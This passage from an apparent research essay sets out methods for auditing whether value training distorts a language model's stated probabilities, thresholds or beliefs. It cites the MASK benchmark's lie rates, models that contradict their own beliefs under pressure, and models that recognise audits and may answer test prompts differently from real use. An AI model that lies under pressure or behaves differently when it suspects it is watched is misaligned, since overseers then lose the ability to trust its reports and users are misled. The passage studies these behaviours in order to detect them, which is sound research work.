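If the report is inflated, recalibration corrects it and the old threshold reappears. If the belief is too low, the model still abstains at a belief of 0.5, but recalibration relabels that point as 0.6, so the threshold seems to have moved. An auditor who used only recalibrated figures would mistake this damaged belief for a changed value. The method is less conclusive when training has changed two things at once, and it doesn't work on models that rarely abstain. Kumaran and colleagues left out a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

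### Pairing value-laden questions with neutral ones

If post-training has made a model more confident about everything, a change in its values is probably not the cause. To check whether confidence has risen across the board, the auditor pairs each value-laden question with a neutral one that has the same structure and true probability. For example, a question about whether a weak grant application with a 20% chance of success will be funded might be paired with a similarly detailed question about whether a train with a 20% chance of arriving late will be late.

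Suppose training raises the forecast for the application from 0.20 to 0.40 and the forecast for the train from 0.20 to 0.25. The general effect of training is then about 0.05, and the remaining 0.15 is specific to the grant question. Either a changed report or a changed belief would produce a specific shift like this. A changed threshold would change the model's advice about the application but not its forecasts.

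The two questions need similar starting probabilities as well as similar wording. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.05 only to 0.13. An auditor who paired a likely value-laden event with an unlikely neutral one would see a difference in probability even if training had shifted the log-odds of both equally. To tell optimism from hedging, the pairs should also include likely good outcomes and unlikely bad ones.

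The most closely matched comparison uses the same question with and without a cue that makes the value relevant, such as the mention of sadness in the warmth experiment.

### Checking whether related probabilities fit together

Training that rewards one kind of statement may leave the model's estimates of related things unchanged. Suppose the original model gives a weak applicant a 30% chance of reaching the shortlist and a 65% chance of a grant from there. The product is 19.5%, close to its direct estimate of 20%. After warmth training, its stated chance of a grant is 40%. If its estimates for the two steps are still 30% and 65%, the stated chance no longer matches them. If they are now 50% and 80%, their product is also 40%, so the estimates agree, as they would if the belief had changed. Training that moved only the threshold shouldn't create new conflicts between the estimates.

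The auditor can also check that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and that the model doesn't rate two events together as more likely than either one alone.

These checks need a comparison with the original model, because models are often inconsistent even without value training. The RLCR models described earlier, for example, were not fully consistent. Consistent figures can also be wrong, as when a model gives 50%, 80% and 40% but the real figures are 30%, 65% and 20%. When a model's figures conflict, the accurate ones can be identified only by checking them against outcomes.

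### Putting pressure on a model to say something false

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to separate what a model says from what it believes. It has 1,500 test cases, each about a claim known to be true or false. In each case, one prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement for a company with something to hide. Other prompts ask about the same claim neutrally. The neutral answer counts as a belief only if it stays the same over three attempts and, for yes-or-no claims, also fits the answers to two related questions. If the model contradicts its belief under pressure, the case counts as a lie. A separate score records whether the belief is true.

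The ten models that Ren and colleagues highlight had lie rates in 2025 ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A single truthfulness score would have combined these opposite trends.

Several later results suggest that honesty depends heavily on how developers train and run a model:

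- Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished cases and gives the percentage on which a model doesn't lie. Scores run from about 42 to 96. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72 without extended reasoning and 82 with it, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 with it.
- A personal blog post, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, previews a rerun with seven newer models. Most of them still fit the old pattern, but two were much more honest than their computing power would predict and were also among the most accurate.
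- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it ran raised its score from 54% to 81%. The weights were the same throughout.

An auditor could run the same procedure before and after value training. If the neutral answers stay the same but the model contradicts them more often, its reports have changed. If it more often gives no definite answer, its threshold for making a claim may have risen. If the neutral answers become less accurate, its beliefs may be damaged. To test calibration, the auditor would have to ask for probabilities in both settings, because MASK in its current form wouldn't detect a change from 20% to 40% in the probability the model assigns to a yes-or-no claim.

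This scoring can make damaged beliefs look like improved honesty. Scale Labs note that a model with no stable belief counts as not lying, so unclear beliefs raise its honesty score. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 cases, and value training then makes its neutral answers inconsistent in a random quarter of the cases. The number of cases scored as lies falls to 30 and the honesty score rises from 60 to 70, although the training has only damaged the model's beliefs. An auditor should therefore report separately how often the model had no stable belief.

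Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying, because an actor who says false lines isn't lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK case in which it plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Its answer included stage directions about its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as though it were writing fiction. This difficulty matters less for an audit of beliefs, because an actor's false line still differs from what the actor believes.

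A more serious problem is that a prompt can change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. When this happens, the neutral answer doesn't show what the model believes under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that present new evidence. An auditor can do the same, and can also ask a related question during the pressured conversation.

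A MASK score may not carry over to other settings. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), the scores of 12 models had no significant relation to how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a real relation, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

### Paying for accuracy

Political scientists have had the same problem with survey respondents. When American surveys ask factual questions about the economy, supporters of the president's party tend to describe it more favourably than opponents do. These respondents may believe their answers, or they may be saying things they don't believe in order to support their party. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, calls the second behaviour cheerleading.

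Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this in *You Cannot be Serious* by paying for correct answers. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were wrong in a way that suited their party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 points. With payment, the gap was 6.1 points. The difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly the whole gap. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also paid for correct answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* and found broadly similar results.

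Prior and colleagues also narrowed the gap without paying people. In 2008, they told another group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research. The gap fell from 9.9 points to 3.4, compared with 3.8 when people were paid. Neither method made a difference among people who knew little about politics, as one would expect if incentives bring out knowledge that people already have.

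A smaller gap doesn't prove that people already knew the right answer. Prior and colleagues accept that an incentive might lead someone to think harder and work out a less partisan answer on the spot. The remaining gap could reflect real differences in belief or a reward too small to overcome party loyalty.

The simplest equivalent for a language model is an appeal for accuracy. The auditor asks each question twice, once plainly and once after telling the model that only accuracy matters and that its forecast will receive a Brier score. If the value-trained model's answers move back toward the original's, training probably changed what it reports rather than what it believes. If training changed its beliefs, the appeal should not move its answers back. The same is true if training changed only its threshold, because the forecasts were never distorted. But the answers would also stay the same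 if the model ignored the appeal, and Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could easily happen. An appeal might also prompt the model to reason for longer, so the auditor should hold the length of the reasoning fixed and make the same appeal to the original model.

A reward during training would be a closer match to money, because it acts on the model directly. The auditor could take a copy of the value-trained model, train it briefly with a Brier reward on only neutral questions about trains, and then ask it the value-laden questions about grants. If the copy's forecasts now distinguish strong applications from weak ones where they didn't before, the information must have been in the model already, because the questions about trains contain no facts about grants. If they still don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the information or the training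 for accuracy may not have carried over from trains to grants.

### Training a second copy on neutral text

The tests so far show what has changed in a model, but not whether its new values caused the change. To find that out, the auditor needs a matched neutral copy, which Sahoo's sycophancy experiment lacked. If the value-trained copy learned from 3,000 letters rewritten to sound kinder, the neutral copy could learn from the original letters with only their layout changed, by the same method and for the same number of steps.

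Suppose ECE is 0.02 for the original model, 0.06 for the neutral copy and 0.08 for the copy trained to be kind. Fine-tuning in general accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 rise, so at most 0.02 can be due to the kindness training. The auditor should compare refinement, thresholds and answers under pressure in the same way.

The warm and cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained come close to this design. But some cold models made fewer errors than the originals, so comparing warm models with cold ones could overstate the harm of warmth.

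Two copies trained for the same number of steps may not change equally, because one goal may require a much larger change to the model than the other. The auditor can measure each copy's KL divergence from the original and compare the copies at points where their divergences are equal.

Chance also affects training. When Jin and colleagues repeated their calibration training three times with different random starts, the results for two of their four models varied noticeably between runs. An auditor therefore needs several separately trained copies of each kind of model before treating a difference of 0.02 as real.

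### Problems with the original model as a standard

Pretraining calibrates a base model to text, so its probabilities can be wrong about the world. Suppose applicants write about grants mostly when they get them, and the base model therefore gives weak applications a 35% chance of success. If value training lowers this to the correct 20%, an auditor who treats the base model as the standard would record the correction as a 15-point distortion. The auditor should score both models against actual outcomes and use the base model only to show what training changed.

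Base models also usually need worked examples in the prompt. Since the prompt affects confidence, the auditor should give both models the same examples and repeat the test in more than one format.

Outside auditors often can't test the original model, because companies that sell access to a model usually don't offer its base version. They can still test the released model by comparing its answers to value-laden and neutral questions, checking whether its probabilities for related claims are consistent, and seeing whether its answers change under pressure. These tests can reveal that some of the model's statements conflict with its other answers, but not whether a consistent error came from value training or was there from the start. An auditor might run the full set of tests on an open model with similar training, but the results may not hold for the commercial one. It would be better if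 developers ran the tests themselves and published the results, and large buyers could ask for this in their contracts.

### Claims that never resolve

Recalibration needs known outcomes, and many claims that value training affects have none. Nobody will find out whether a harsher letter would have made an applicant give up, or whether answering a request that the model refused would have led to harm. Other claims take decades to resolve.

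When a claim has no outcome to check, an auditor can substitute questions that do, but these may not be typical. For example, value training may distort forecasts about grants less than it distorts judgments about people's feelings. To test the original claims, the auditor has to rely on coherence, on separate requests for estimates and advice, and on changes from the original model. If a model is consistent in every setting and its forecasts have moved, these tests can show that it probably believes something new, but not whether the new belief is better or worse.

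### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit may answer more carefully than it does with ordinary users. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the instructions in MASK looked like ones they would receive in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts, it often suggested a researcher in AI safety or machine learning. Being asked may have raised the suspicion, so these answers don't prove that models notice an audit while responding to it. But the translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6, described in the previous section, suggest that some models notice.

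An auditor could draw two wrong conclusions when a model recognizes a test. If the model gives accurate probabilities only when it suspects a test, the auditor will miss the distorted ones it reports at other times. If it treats the test as fiction, the auditor may record lies that the model would never tell a real user.

As a precaution, evaluators can hide the questions inside ordinary work, such as a budget spreadsheet based on real applications, and compare the answers with those from an open test. Different answers show that the model's reports depend on who seems to be asking, but matching answers don't rule this out, because the model may have identified both as tests.

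Auditors can't yet rely on automatic lie detectors for this problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors were barely better than models that had only been prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them. Auditors can also use truth probes, but the probes themselves may shift with training.

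### The tests side by side

The table gives the results to expect if training has changed only one of the three things. A biased belief and a loss of information lead to different results when the auditor recalibrates, so the cell for that test lists both results.

| Test | Changed report | Changed threshold | Changed belief | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on held-out data | Corrected score matches the original's if the correction suits each topic | Figures match before correction | Biased: score recovers. Information lost: score stays worse | Unknown topics, a correction from different data, small samples |
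| Ask for the probability apart from the advice | Letter and budget use different figures | Figures stay the same, advice changes | The new figure appears everywhere | A habit of giving high numbers in every setting |
| Vary the stakes and fit the threshold | Moves only with raw confidence | Moves with raw and recalibrated confidence | Moves only with recalibrated confidence | A model that ignores the stakes, or several changes at once |
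| Pair value-laden and neutral questions | Figures shift more on value-laden questions | Advice shifts, figures don't | Figures shift more on value-laden questions | Pairs with unequal difficulty or starting probabilities |
| Check related probabilities | The stated figure conflicts with its parts | No new conflicts | The parts move with the whole | Conflicts that the original model already had |
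| Apply pressure, as in MASK | Statements depart from neutral answers | The model commits itself more or less often | Neutral answers change | Role-play, or prompts that change the belief |
| Appeal for accuracy | Figures move back toward the original's | No distorted figure to correct | Figures stay where they are | A model that ignores the appeal or reasons for longer |
| Train a copy on neutral text | The neutral copy keeps the original's reports | The neutral copy keeps the original's thresholds | The neutral copy keeps the original's beliefs | Unequal amounts of change, or chance differences between runs |
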